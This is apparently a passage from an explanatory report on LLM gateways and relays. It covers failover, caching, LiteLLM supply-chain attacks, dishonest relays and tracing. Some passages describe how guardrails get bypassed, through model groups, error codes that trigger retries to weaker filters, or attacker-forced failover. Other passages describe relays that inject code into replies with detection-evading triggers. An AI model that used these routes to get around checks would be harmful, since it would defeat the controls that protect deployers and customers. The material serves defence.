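Availability drops to about 99.90%, or 44 minutes of downtime a month, roughly 40 times as long as before. A third provider exposed to the same cause would cut that by less than a minute. The gateway is also a shared cause of failure. If it is down 0.1% of the time, the application loses about 43 minutes a month, however many providers it has. This supports Manuja's advice to run several gateways.

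The second provider may also run short of capacity, because other customers of the failed provider are switching to it too. If the shop sends 1,000 requests a minute and its limit with the second provider is 600, it loses 40% of its requests.

Retries can make an outage longer. If the gateway tries each call three times, and the application tries each gateway request three times, one customer message can produce nine calls. A thousand messages a minute then become up to 9,000 calls, and a provider that could have recovered under normal load stays overloaded. To prevent this, known as a retry storm, engineers let only one layer retry, lengthen the wait after each attempt and add a random delay so that clients don't all retry at once. They also use a circuit breaker, which temporarily stops calls to a failing provider.

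### Why failover can change safety

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that deployers have good reason to keep a second model ready. But switching to it can change much more than answer quality, so deployers should test each model before adding it to the failover list.

| What may differ | What can go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and refusals | The second model answers harmful requests that the first would refuse, or refuses ordinary customers | Run the same harmful and harmless prompts through both |
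| Context limit | Software shortens a long conversation and cuts out the shop's instructions | Send conversations that exceed the smaller limit |
| Tool format | The model picks the wrong tool or puts a value in the wrong field | Run every tool on a test account, including calls that permissions should block |
| Guardrail coverage | A check runs for the first model but not the second | Force a switch and look for each verdict in the log |
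| Data terms | The second provider stores prompts or uses them for training | Check the contract and account settings |
| Capacity | The second provider rejects much of the traffic | Send the full expected load |

The data terms should cover every company a request passes through. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) points out that intermediaries such as OpenRouter can inspect prompts and tool data. If a shop has promised customers that no outside company keeps their messages, even a short outage could break that promise if the gateway reroutes messages to a provider that stores them.

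Test results go out of date because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Sending about 1% of everyday traffic to the backup model would reveal many problems before an outage does. For a refund request, an error message may be safer than an answer from the backup model.

A gateway also has to distinguish an outage from a blocked message. In LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, the sample response to a blocked message has error code 500, which normally means a server has failed. Many programs retry automatically after that code. If the shop's application does, it will resend the blocked message, and an application with its own failover list might send it to a provider with weaker filters. AISIX, another gateway, returns code 422 for a blocked message, and programs are less likely to treat that code as an outage.

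An attacker may be able to trigger a switch to the second model. If the application fails over whenever it reaches the first provider's rate limit, someone can send enough traffic to reach that limit, and later requests will go to the second model. Per-user rate limits make this harder.

### Do guardrails cover retried and streamed replies?

A guardrail can be active on a gateway and still miss requests that arrive by another route. *Guardrail Behavior*, a guide to AISIX, describes a deployer who attaches a keyword guardrail to model *m*, then puts *m* in a group *g*. The guardrail checks requests addressed to *m* but not those addressed to *g*, even when *m* answers them. A deployer who creates a group to add failover could therefore bypass the guardrail without changing its settings. Attaching the guardrail to the group prevents this. AISIX sets the list of guardrails once for each request,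 so a retry on another model in the group doesn't change it.

Cloudflare's gateway checks only the prompt, not the reply, when it can't determine the model's type, according to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*. If a provider fails and the gateway switches to a model whose type it can't determine, customers could receive unchecked replies.

LiteLLM had a fault of this kind until March 2026. Output guardrails set on an individual model ran on streamed replies but not on non-streamed ones (michelligabriele, 2026, *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*). A deployer who tested only streaming would not have noticed the fault.

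The gateways also treat streamed replies differently:

| Gateway | What happens to a streamed reply |
|---|---|
| AISIX | Holds text until the check passes, or only records matches if the guardrail is in monitor mode |
| LiteLLM, built-in guardrails such as Bedrock's | Holds the whole reply until it passes, by default |
| LiteLLM, custom output guardrails in the standard mode | Delivers the reply, then checks and logs it |
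| Cloudflare | Holds the reply on one address, but only logs the verdict on the other |

If someone replaces a built-in LiteLLM guardrail with custom code, the new check may therefore only record unwanted text after the customer has read it, instead of blocking it. LiteLLM has a separate method for custom code that needs to filter a stream. LiteLLM can also run an input check at the same time as the model call. This check can block a message, but if it masks a phone number, the request may still go out with the real one.

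AISIX doesn't screen uploaded files or the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The usage record doesn't show that files went unscreened.

### Exact and semantic caches

A cache stores replies so the gateway can answer a repeated question without calling a model. An exact cache reduces each request to a short code, called a hash, and reuses a reply only when the hashes match. In LiteLLM's *Caching*, the hash covers the whole request, so any change to the conversation requires a new model call.

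A semantic cache can also match messages that are worded differently. It compares messages as vectors, as Yelp's document search does, and reuses the reply to the closest earlier message if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The *ai-cache* documentation for Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, lists a default threshold of 0.95. In its example, "What is Apache APISIX?" and "Can you explain what Apache APISIX is?" have a similarity of 0.9487, so they match only because the example lowers the threshold to 0.92.

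The threshold can't help if the cache compares too little of the conversation. By default, Apache APISIX's semantic cache compares only the user's latest message. If one customer asks "How long will that take?" about a refund and another asks the same question about a delivery, the second could get the first one's answer at any threshold because the messages are identical. TrueFoundry reduces this risk by comparing the last message semantically and requiring the rest of the request to match exactly. LiteLLM warns that semantic caching "goes badly wrong on agentic traffic".

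### How often does a semantic cache answer the wrong question?

"How do I pause my subscription?" and "How do I cancel my subscription?" have similar vectors but need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, measured such errors on 60,000 chat requests and 150,000 search queries. Each stream started with an empty cache. They counted a reused answer as wrong if the benchmark put the two questions in different groups. All the figures below are shares of all requests:

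| Threshold | Chat: answered from cache | Chat: wrong answer | Search: answered from cache | Search: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 28.1% | 4.66% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 10.9% | 1.37% |

The true error rates are lower. Xin and Abouelseoud had one person check a sample without seeing the benchmark's labels, and estimate that 82% of the chat answers and 88% of the search answers labelled wrong at a similarity of 0.97 or more were usable. Many of the matched questions differed only in word order. With that correction, a threshold of 0.97 gives wrong answers to about 0.9% of chat requests and 0.6% of search queries.

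The correction helps much less at a threshold of 0.80. About 7% of chat requests and a fifth of search queries would still get a wrong answer, although this estimate depends on only 50 checked pairs from each collection with similarities between 0.80 and 0.97. A shop should therefore start with a high threshold and accept smaller savings.

A second check can recover some of those savings. Xin and Abouelseoud used a small model to compare the new question with the stored answer when their similarity was between 0.80 and 0.97. This check added an estimated 9 to 19 milliseconds per request on average. Without further training, the model slightly improved results on chat but made them worse on search. After training on examples from the same traffic, it did better than a plain threshold at all 18 settings tested across three datasets.

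Training worked less well on real customer support messages from Twitter. It raised the chance that the model ranked a usable answer above an unusable one from 67% to 72% on Amazon's messages, but lowered it from 86% to 68% on Comcast's. Xin and Abouelseoud blame the drop on a change in Comcast's data, where the share of close matches with a reusable answer rose from 1% in the training period to 5% in the test period. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) shows that a plain threshold set on early traffic is also vulnerable to such changes and can exceed its permitted error rate.

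### Answers stored under old rules

A cached answer can also become wrong if the rules change after the gateway stores it. Suppose the assistant tells a customer on Monday how to repair a kettle's wiring, and on Tuesday the shop adds an output guardrail that blocks electrical repair advice. If another customer then asks the same question, the gateway may return Monday's answer without calling the model.

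Whether a new guardrail catches an answer cached before it was added depends on where the guardrail runs. A gateway that checks every reply just before delivery can block the old answer, but one that checks only new replies from the model will let it through until it expires. By default, that takes an hour in Apache APISIX's exact cache and a day in its semantic cache. Neither Apache APISIX's nor LiteLLM's caching documentation covers whether output guardrails run on cached replies, so a deployer has to test this by caching a reply that contains a harmless phrase, adding a rule that blocks the phrase and repeating the question.

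TrueFoundry warns that an identical request can return an out-of-date cached answer, and that a new version of a policy needs its own cache boundary. The simplest way to create one is to put the policy's version number in the cache key, so that changing the policy makes every older answer unreachable. Clearing the cache also works, but only if someone remembers to do it. The same precaution applies when the refund period changes.

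Wrong cached answers may also be hard to trace. In a deployment that Intel documents, a cache hit skips the later steps, including the one that writes to the logging tool.

### What can a cache reveal about other users?

A poorly configured cache can send a reply containing one customer's order details to another customer. By default, Apache APISIX separates its cache by route but not by customer. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) traces this kind of leak to cache keys that leave out the customer or organisation, and adds that an agent may carry the leaked data into later tool calls. Questions about a particular order are best kept out of a shared cache.

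Prompt caches leak information less directly. The software that runs the model saves the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. The model still writes a new reply, but it starts sooner, so timing can show that someone has already sent a particular text. Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Where the Savings Go* that when separate accounts shared such a cache on a test server, one account could tell almost without error whether another had recently sent a given passage of 256 tokens or more.

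Commercial providers usually separate these caches by account or organisation. This doesn't protect a gateway's users from one another if the gateway sends all their requests through one provider account. To separate their caches, the gateway has to pass a different marker for each group of users, where the provider supports this, or use separate accounts.

Completely separating users' caches delays responses. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that it increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a smaller model and 8.3% to 38.9% on a larger one. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) predicts that per-user caches would keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long matching openings. This applies less to a shop's assistant, where every request starts with the same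 system prompt.

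## What are the security risks of a gateway?

A shared cache can reveal pieces of other people's requests. A breach of the gateway is much worse, because every prompt and reply passes through it and it stores the API keys for every provider.

### Why one break-in exposes everything

A request sent through a gateway uses two encrypted connections, one from the application to the gateway and another from the gateway to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway holds the whole exchange in plain text between these connections, including tool calls and any passwords in the traffic. The gateway needs this access for much of its work, such as screening messages for jailbreaks and masking phone numbers.

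An intruder can therefore copy customers' conversations, or steal the provider keys and run models at the company's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. The intruder can also change replies. Suppose the model correctly proposes paying Harbour Paper's usual account, ending 4417. The intruder could change the number to 9032, and the bookkeeper's assistant couldn't detect the change. Checking the account number against the supplier record would still stop the payment, provided the check runs after the reply has left the gateway.

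### The March package compromise

LiteLLM makes the most popular open-source gateway. Companies install it from PyPI, the public library of Python packages, or as a container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. Attackers put malware in the gateway's official releases twice in 2026.

The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the build, which held the permanent credentials for publishing releases. They believe the attackers took those credentials. On 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code.

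According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the compromised LiteLLM packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. Coopersmith warned a security mailing list the same day, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026), that the malware in one version ran every time Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The malware also set up a disguised background service that fetched further instructions, according to the official advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), so deleting the package was not enough to clean a machine.

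LiteLLM's report identifies three exposed groups:

- people who installed or upgraded the package from PyPI that day without pinning a version;
- people who built their own container image in the same way;
- people whose other software, such as an agent framework, fetched LiteLLM automatically.

People in the last group may not have known that they used LiteLLM. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service, its official container image, installations from source code, or anyone who stayed on an earlier version. According to LangWatch's *a note on the litellm vulnerability*, pinned versions kept the malware out of the company's products.

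### Flaws in the genuine program

A genuine release can also expose a gateway to attack if it has a serious flaw. In late March, Dholakia and Jaff reported that their investigation so far had found no way to attack the gateway without logging in. By the end of April, attackers were exploiting a flaw in the step that checks a caller's key, only days after the flaw became public. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* that it let them read the gateway's database and possibly change it. By 11 May, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to use.

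On 8 June, CISA added a second LiteLLM flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports. This flaw let attackers run commands on the server. The two flaws scored 9.3 and 8.7 on the standard ten-point severity scale.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login, so an attacker could get in without exploiting a software flaw. Wiz also found that the feature for writing custom guardrails in code let a logged-in user take full control of the server. A deployer who installs a gateway partly to run guardrails can therefore give attackers a new way to attack the system.

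Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, covered another group of flaws in October. On 6 December, OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), a list of security threats, added a flaw that lets an outsider read files without logging in and has the maximum severity score of 10.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers find the flaw. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers can use AI agents to work out an attack immediately from a public patch, before users have had time to upgrade. In October it announced a private registry that will deliver fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. This protects customers with access to the registry, but everyone else runs the flawed version for longer.

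### The October compromise

The second attack on LiteLLM's releases started with a mistake in May. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the sequence:

1. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running agents went into a public code repository. LiteLLM removed the file and identified the key as one to revoke, but never revoked it.
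2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found an access token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, where the company keeps its code. The system only needed to propose code changes, but this token allowed almost anything.
3. The attacker collected two engineers' tokens and tried to point the release process at a malicious copy of the code. Approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off.
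4. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The last step normally required approval from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish bug fixes faster. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

| | 24 March | 21 October |
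|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | A compromised security scanner | A published key that LiteLLM had not revoked |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official container image | Clean | Malicious for up to 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Signature on the image | Not yet in use | Genuine |

Precautions that had worked in March failed in October. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), a German news report, lists the container labels that led to the malware, including "latest" and "main-stable". A deployer who switched to the official image after March and let it update automatically could have installed the malware through one of these labels.

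After March, LiteLLM also began signing its images so that customers could verify where they came from. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, so attackers have no stored key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still produce a valid signature.

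The October malware took provider keys from the gateway's database, along with cloud credentials and saved passwords. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims is unknown but probably lower, because automated systems often download the same package many times. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release, though companies have little reason to announce one voluntarily. LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

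Investigators later linked the March campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members.

### Protecting a company's own gateway

Several defences help, but most of them address only some of these attacks.

| Defence | Against a malicious release | Against a flaw in the genuine program |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the version and wait before upgrading | Works if someone else finds the malware first | Can make things worse by delaying a fix |
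| Use short-lived, narrow keys | Limits what a thief can do | Limits what a thief can do |
| Keep the admin interface off the public internet | No help, because the malware runs inside | Keeps out most outsiders |
| Let the gateway connect only to approved providers | May stop malware from sending secrets out | May stop an intruder from sending data out |

Waiting one day before each upgrade would have avoided both malicious releases. But attackers exploited the April database flaw within days of its publication, so a deployer who always waits a week would install some fixes too late. A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary releases and review security fixes at once. The review is needed because an attacker can present malware as an urgent fix. For container images, the deployer has to pin the hash of the contents, because the publisher can move a label such as "latest" to a different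 image.

If the master key published in May had expired after 30 days, the October attack would have failed at its first step. A token that could only propose changes to one repository would have helped at the second step, because it could not have been used to switch off the release rules. Expiry gives less protection while malware is still running on the gateway, because the malware can steal each new key as it arrives.

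Blocking internet access to the admin interface takes little work and deals with the open gateways that Wiz found. Staff can still reach it through the company's private network. But the part of the gateway that receives model requests may have to stay reachable from the internet, so this step may not protect against flaws like the one in April, which was in the check on those requests.

### Would scattered keys be safer?

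A company could avoid a gateway by giving each application its own provider keys. Suppose it has 20 equally important applications, each with a 2% chance of leaking its keys in a given year, while a gateway would have a 1% chance. The average number of applications exposed per year is:

- separate keys: 20 × 2% = 0.4
- gateway: 1% × 20 = 0.2

The gateway therefore does less damage on average if it is less likely to leak than a typical application. With separate keys and independent leaks, the company has a 33% chance of at least one leak in the year (1 − 0.98²⁰), usually affecting a single application. With a gateway, the chance of a leak is only 1%, but it would expose every application at once. A hospital might reasonably accept several small leaks to avoid one that exposes every patient's conversations.

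Separate keys also give less independence than this calculation assumes. In March, the malware reached applications that had LiteLLM installed as a software library, whether or not they used a central gateway. If all 20 applications use the same library, one malicious release can expose all of them.

A gateway makes it easier to clean up after credentials are stolen. After the October attack, LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the malicious version to assume that their credentials were stolen. A company with a gateway knows where its provider keys are. If the keys were spread across 20 applications, it could miss one during the cleanup, as LiteLLM itself did in May. A leak from a single application also does less harm, because that application holds only a gateway key with its own budget and limits.

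For a company with many applications, a gateway that staff patch promptly and keep off the public internet seems safer than keys scattered across those applications. A neglected gateway with a default password is worse than either. Running several gateways, as Manuja recommends for reliability, also limits the damage from a stolen key if each gateway has its own provider accounts. Running several does not protect against a malicious software release that all of them install.

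### What dishonest relays do

A relay has the same access as a company's own gateway, but an outside company runs it, so the customer has to trust the operator as well as the software. People use relays because they are cheaper, accept more forms of payment or offer models that are unavailable in their country.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 relays, 28 paid and 400 free. They planted their own credentials to see whether anyone would use them.

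| What the relays did | Number of relays |
|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into replies | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used triggers designed to evade detection | 2 |
| Touched the researchers' planted Amazon credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a planted key | 1 |

About 2% of the relays injected code and 4% touched the Amazon credentials. One of the 28 paid relays was dishonest, but this sample is too small to show whether paid relays are safer. The true rates may be higher, because a relay that attacks only when it receives a particular keyword or tool name will pass most tests.

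An honest relay can also expose its customers if it sends their traffic through someone else's system. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly secured decoy relays, which attracted two billion tokens of traffic. That traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was set to run without asking for approval, so a malicious command in a reply could have run immediately.

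### Do relays deliver what customers pay for?

A relay may also send requests to a cheaper model or charge for tokens that the customer didn't use. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both for such problems. The researchers sent each relay and the official API the same factual questions, chosen because the official model answers them correctly and cheaper models tend to miss them.

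Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave answers noticeably different from the official ones, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With samples this small, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A difference also doesn't prove that a relay substituted a cheaper model, because added instructions, changed settings or cached replies can have the same effect. Six relays differed in both rounds of testing, 11 to 18 days apart. But seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model that Wu and colleagues tested twice changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse, so a customer who tests a relay only once may get the wrong impression.

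Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had disabled tools, but none did in the second. An application can guard against this by refusing any tool call it didn't permit.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens add 30 cents to each request. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of the six had reported extra tokens and charged for them. A customer who compares the bill only with the relay's own usage report would find nothing wrong. The customer also can't tell whether the relay added a long hidden prompt or inflated the count.

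Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected code in 3,332 replies from 20 relays, which doesn't contradict the earlier study. If 2.1% of all relays inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. The 20 relays also differed from those in the earlier study because they had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal, and the test requests contained no credentials that might trigger an attack.

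### Replies signed by the provider

An application can partly defend itself against a relay by restricting what its agent may do and screening replies for anything unusual. Liu and colleagues tested such defences, and Xie and colleagues report that attackers could evade each one. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that these checks only partly protect coding agents, and they call for providers to guarantee the integrity of their replies.

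A provider could do this with a digital signature. It would hash the request and the reply together and sign the result with its private key. The application would then use the provider's public key to check that the signature matches what it sent and received. If a relay had changed the account number from 4417 to 9032, the check would fail, and the application would refuse to make the payment.

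The protection a signature gives depends on what it covers. If it covers only the reply, a relay can alter the request without detection, or return a genuine reply to someone else's question. If it leaves out the model's name, the relay can substitute a cheaper model from the same provider. Including the token counts would let customers check their bills. A signature does not stop a relay from reading the conversation or copying a password from it.

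A gateway also invalidates the signature when it makes useful changes to a reply, such as replacing {PHONE_1} with the customer's number. The application could check the signature first and restore the number itself. Alternatively, the gateway could add a signed record of its changes, but then the application would have to trust the gateway again.

Deployers can't yet rely on this defence. Crosley (2026) notes in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs its tool calls. None of the four agent frameworks they tested, including Claude Code and Codex, checked whether a reply had changed on the way.

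### Gateways in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues built a gateway called AEGIS that hides conversations from its operator and needs no help from the provider. It uses an enclave, a part of the processor whose contents even the computer's administrator can't read or alter.

1. The hardware calculates a hash of the program loaded into the enclave and signs a statement containing it. This is called attestation.
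2. Software on the user's side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version that someone has audited.
3. If they match, it sends the encrypted request, which only the enclave can decrypt.
4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to one of a fixed set of providers and returns the reply unchanged.

The rest of the gateway runs outside the enclave, where it checks logins, chooses an account and counts usage without access to the text. In Xie and colleagues' tests, AEGIS blocked all four types of attack described in *Your Agent Is Mine* and added about six milliseconds to each request.

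Attestation proves which program is running, but a harmful program can also have a valid attestation, so someone has to audit the code. AEGIS keeps the part that handles conversations to 851 lines to make this practical. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in this code, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Ten faults are too few to show how reliably an agent would find one that an attacker had hidden carefully.

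The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks on the processor. The part outside the enclave supplies the provider's key, so an intruder there could steal the key, but not the conversations.

A company that wants its gateway to mask personal data or check for jailbreaks would lose those functions with AEGIS, because the enclave only passes text through. The company could move the checks into each application, but it would lose the convenience of running them in one place. It could also put them inside the enclave, but then there would be far more than 851 lines of code to audit.

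## What must be recorded to explain a bad answer?

A customer who gets the wrong refund deadline makes the same complaint whether the document search, the router, the gateway or the model caused the error. Staff can find the cause only if each component recorded what it did and those records are linked to that customer's request.

### Metrics, logs and traces

A metric is a number that software measures repeatedly, such as the share of requests that fail each minute. It shows when something changed, but not what happened to a particular customer. A log is a dated record of one event, such as a guardrail blocking a message. A trace follows a single request, so it can show where a delay or mistake began.

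Storing every trace is expensive, so many systems keep only a sample. llm-d, an open-source system for running models, keeps 10% by default and records no prompts or replies. If a shop sampled at the same rate, about nine in ten complaints would concern requests with no trace. Keeping every failed request as well would not help much, because the software usually records a wrong answer as a success. The shop could instead keep every trace for a few weeks, until most complaints have arrived, and then delete most of the traces.

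Operators usually watch these metrics:

| Metric | Definition | What a sudden change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Time from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the reply | The provider is overloaded or prompts have grown |
| Tokens per second | Tokens in the reply, divided by the time spent writing them | The provider is overloaded or another model is answering |
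| Cost | Tokens multiplied by their price, per request or per customer | An agent is stuck in a loop or the router has changed |
| Error rate | Share of requests that end in a technical failure | A provider or the gateway is failing |
| Share flagged | Messages a guardrail flags, divided by the messages it checks | An attack has begun or someone has changed the guardrail |
| Share sent to each model | Requests each model answers, divided by all requests | The router or the traffic has changed |
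| Failover rate | Requests that fail over to a backup, divided by all requests | A provider is failing or the shop has reached a rate limit |

Suppose the time to first token is 0.8 seconds and the model writes 400 tokens over the next four seconds, a speed of 100 tokens a second. If an output check holds back the whole reply, the application should also measure how long the customer waits to see any text.

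Retries can distort these numbers. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, recommends that one span cover a whole model call, including automatic retries. If the span covers only the successful attempt, the recorded time leaves out the customer's wait for the failed one.

Token counts can also mislead. OpenAI's input token count includes tokens read from a cache, while Anthropic leaves them out of its main count and reports them separately. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them cached, OpenAI's field would show 10,000 and Anthropic's would show 1,000. A cost chart that copied both numbers would make the Anthropic call look a tenth the size. Holloran's remedy is to add up Anthropic's separate counts before the data reaches the chart.

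All seven metrics can look normal while the assistant gives customers the wrong deadline, since a wrong answer can be quick and cheap.

### Tracing one wrong answer

Suppose a shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 on 1 November. On 3 December, a customer asks, "How many days do I have to return an unused kettle?" and the assistant answers, "You have 60 days." The customer later complains, and staff open the trace, whose values are invented here:

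| Time (ms) | Step | Recorded values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gateway receives the question | Trace 7f3a, system prompt version 52 |
| 10–60 | Input guardrail | Version 12, score 0.04, threshold 0.5, allowed |
| 60–180 | Retrieval | "Returns policy", version 3, similarity 0.91; "Kettle care", version 1, similarity 0.78; search index built on 28 October |
| 180–200 | Router | Version 8, chose the small model; reason: predicted success of 0.92 at low cost |
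| 200–500 | First model call | Small model, rejected because the shop was over its rate limit |
| 500–700 | Gateway waits | Failover to the backup model |
| 700–2,300 | Second model call | Backup model answered; 1,150 tokens in, 160 out |
| 2,300–2,400 | Output check | Version 5, grounding score 0.94, threshold 0.7, passed |

The trace shows staff two possible causes of the bad answer. The search returned version 3 of the returns policy, which is out of date, and a backup model answered instead of the one the router had chosen. The output check doesn't help staff decide between them, because it only checked whether the reply agreed with the retrieved article, which it did.

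Staff can separate the suspects by asking the question again and changing one thing at a time:

| Documents in the prompt | Backup model | Small model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the trace | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| The current returns policy | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

Changing the documents corrects the answer but changing the model doesn't, so this is a retrieval error. The index date explains the error, because the shop built the index four days before the policy changed and hadn't updated it since.

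Other results would have indicated a different cause. If the current policy had been in the prompt and only the backup model had answered wrongly, the cause would have been the failover. If the small model had answered the customer, and it got the answer wrong with the right policy while the strong model got it right, the cause would have been a routing error. Staff should run each combination several times, because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary.

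Without the trace, the shop might have moved all questions about returns to the strong model and paid more for the same wrong answer.

### How well can models find the fault?

An agent's trace can run to hundreds of steps, so companies would like a model to find the fault, but models did this poorly in early tests. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a 2025 study of failures in 127 multi-agent systems, found that the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best result for finding the exact step was 14.2%. On *TRAIL*, a benchmark from the same year with 148 human-labelled traces, the best model scored 11% on finding both the type and the location of errors.

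Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do. Still, a model's diagnosis is best treated as a suggestion for what to replay. Rerunning the request with the suspected step corrected tests the diagnosis much better than asking a second model whether it agrees.

### What each component must record

The kettle investigation worked because the trace recorded the document versions and the name of the model that actually answered. It would have been much harder if either had been missing.

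| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Guardrail | Its version, what it checked, the score, the threshold and the decision; also whether it failed to run |
| Retrieval | The search query, the date of the index, and each document's name, version and similarity |
| Router | Its version, the models it considered, their scores, the choice and the reason |
| Gateway | The model requested, the model that answered, every retry and its cause, any cached reply, tokens and cost |
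| Application | The version of the system prompt, any tool calls and the text the customer saw |

Some routers already record most of what they should. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router records which model was originally requested, which model it selected, the routing strategy and the reason for the choice. It also records whether it found personal data or a jailbreak and what it did about them. An add-on that vLLM (2026) introduced in January keeps the request and reply with the routing decision, so engineers can investigate a wrong choice from a single record.

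Guardrail records can be less detailed. According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, its guardrail toolkit gives each guardrail a span with its name, its type and whether it stopped the request, but there is no standard field for its score, threshold or version. The toolkit's newer, experimental engine stores the reason for a block only if the deployer has turned on message content capture. One way of calling the guardrails in that engine produces no spans, so a working guardrail could go unrecorded.

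### The state of OpenTelemetry's conventions

A trace that crosses several companies' products is useful only if those products name things the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common formats for metrics, logs and traces, and its conventions for generative AI set the field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, so a failover would show up as a difference between the two. It also defines spans for retrieval and tool calls.

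The conventions have grown quickly. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists recent additions, including the retrieval span, metrics for streaming and an event for recording evaluation results. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in the repository still had "Development" status, so names can still change.

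Field names can change between versions of the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions. One version replaced the field for the AI system with a field for the provider. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warns that a dashboard filtering on an old name may miss part of the data without showing an error. Fngi suggests converting all field names to one set before storing them, and checking regularly that the dashboard covers all the traffic.

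The conventions also have gaps in the areas most important to this subject. TrueFoundry records cost, guardrails, semantic caching, load balancing and rate limits under its own names because the conventions have no equivalents. Microsoft has added a guardrail span to its own library and attaches it to the model call or tool call that the guardrail protects. Until vendors agree on such a span, a deployer with two guardrail products will probably have to translate between their records.

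The provider field does not prove which provider answered. Many companies offer models through OpenAI's request format, so OpenTelemetry warns that the field may differ from the actual provider. The name of the model that answered may help identify the provider, but a dishonest relay can report any name.

By default, the conventions leave out prompts, replies and retrieved documents, because they often contain personal data. Holloran adds that a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. The default is sensible, but it would have left out the evidence that solved the kettle case. A deployer can record document names and versions in the trace and keep the text in a separate store that few staff can open.

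Adding all these records takes work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents do much of that work for each new software framework, while engineers review the plan and the code.

### Finding wrong answers before customers complain

A trace explains an answer that someone already suspects. To find the others, deployers combine several methods, each with a different blind spot.

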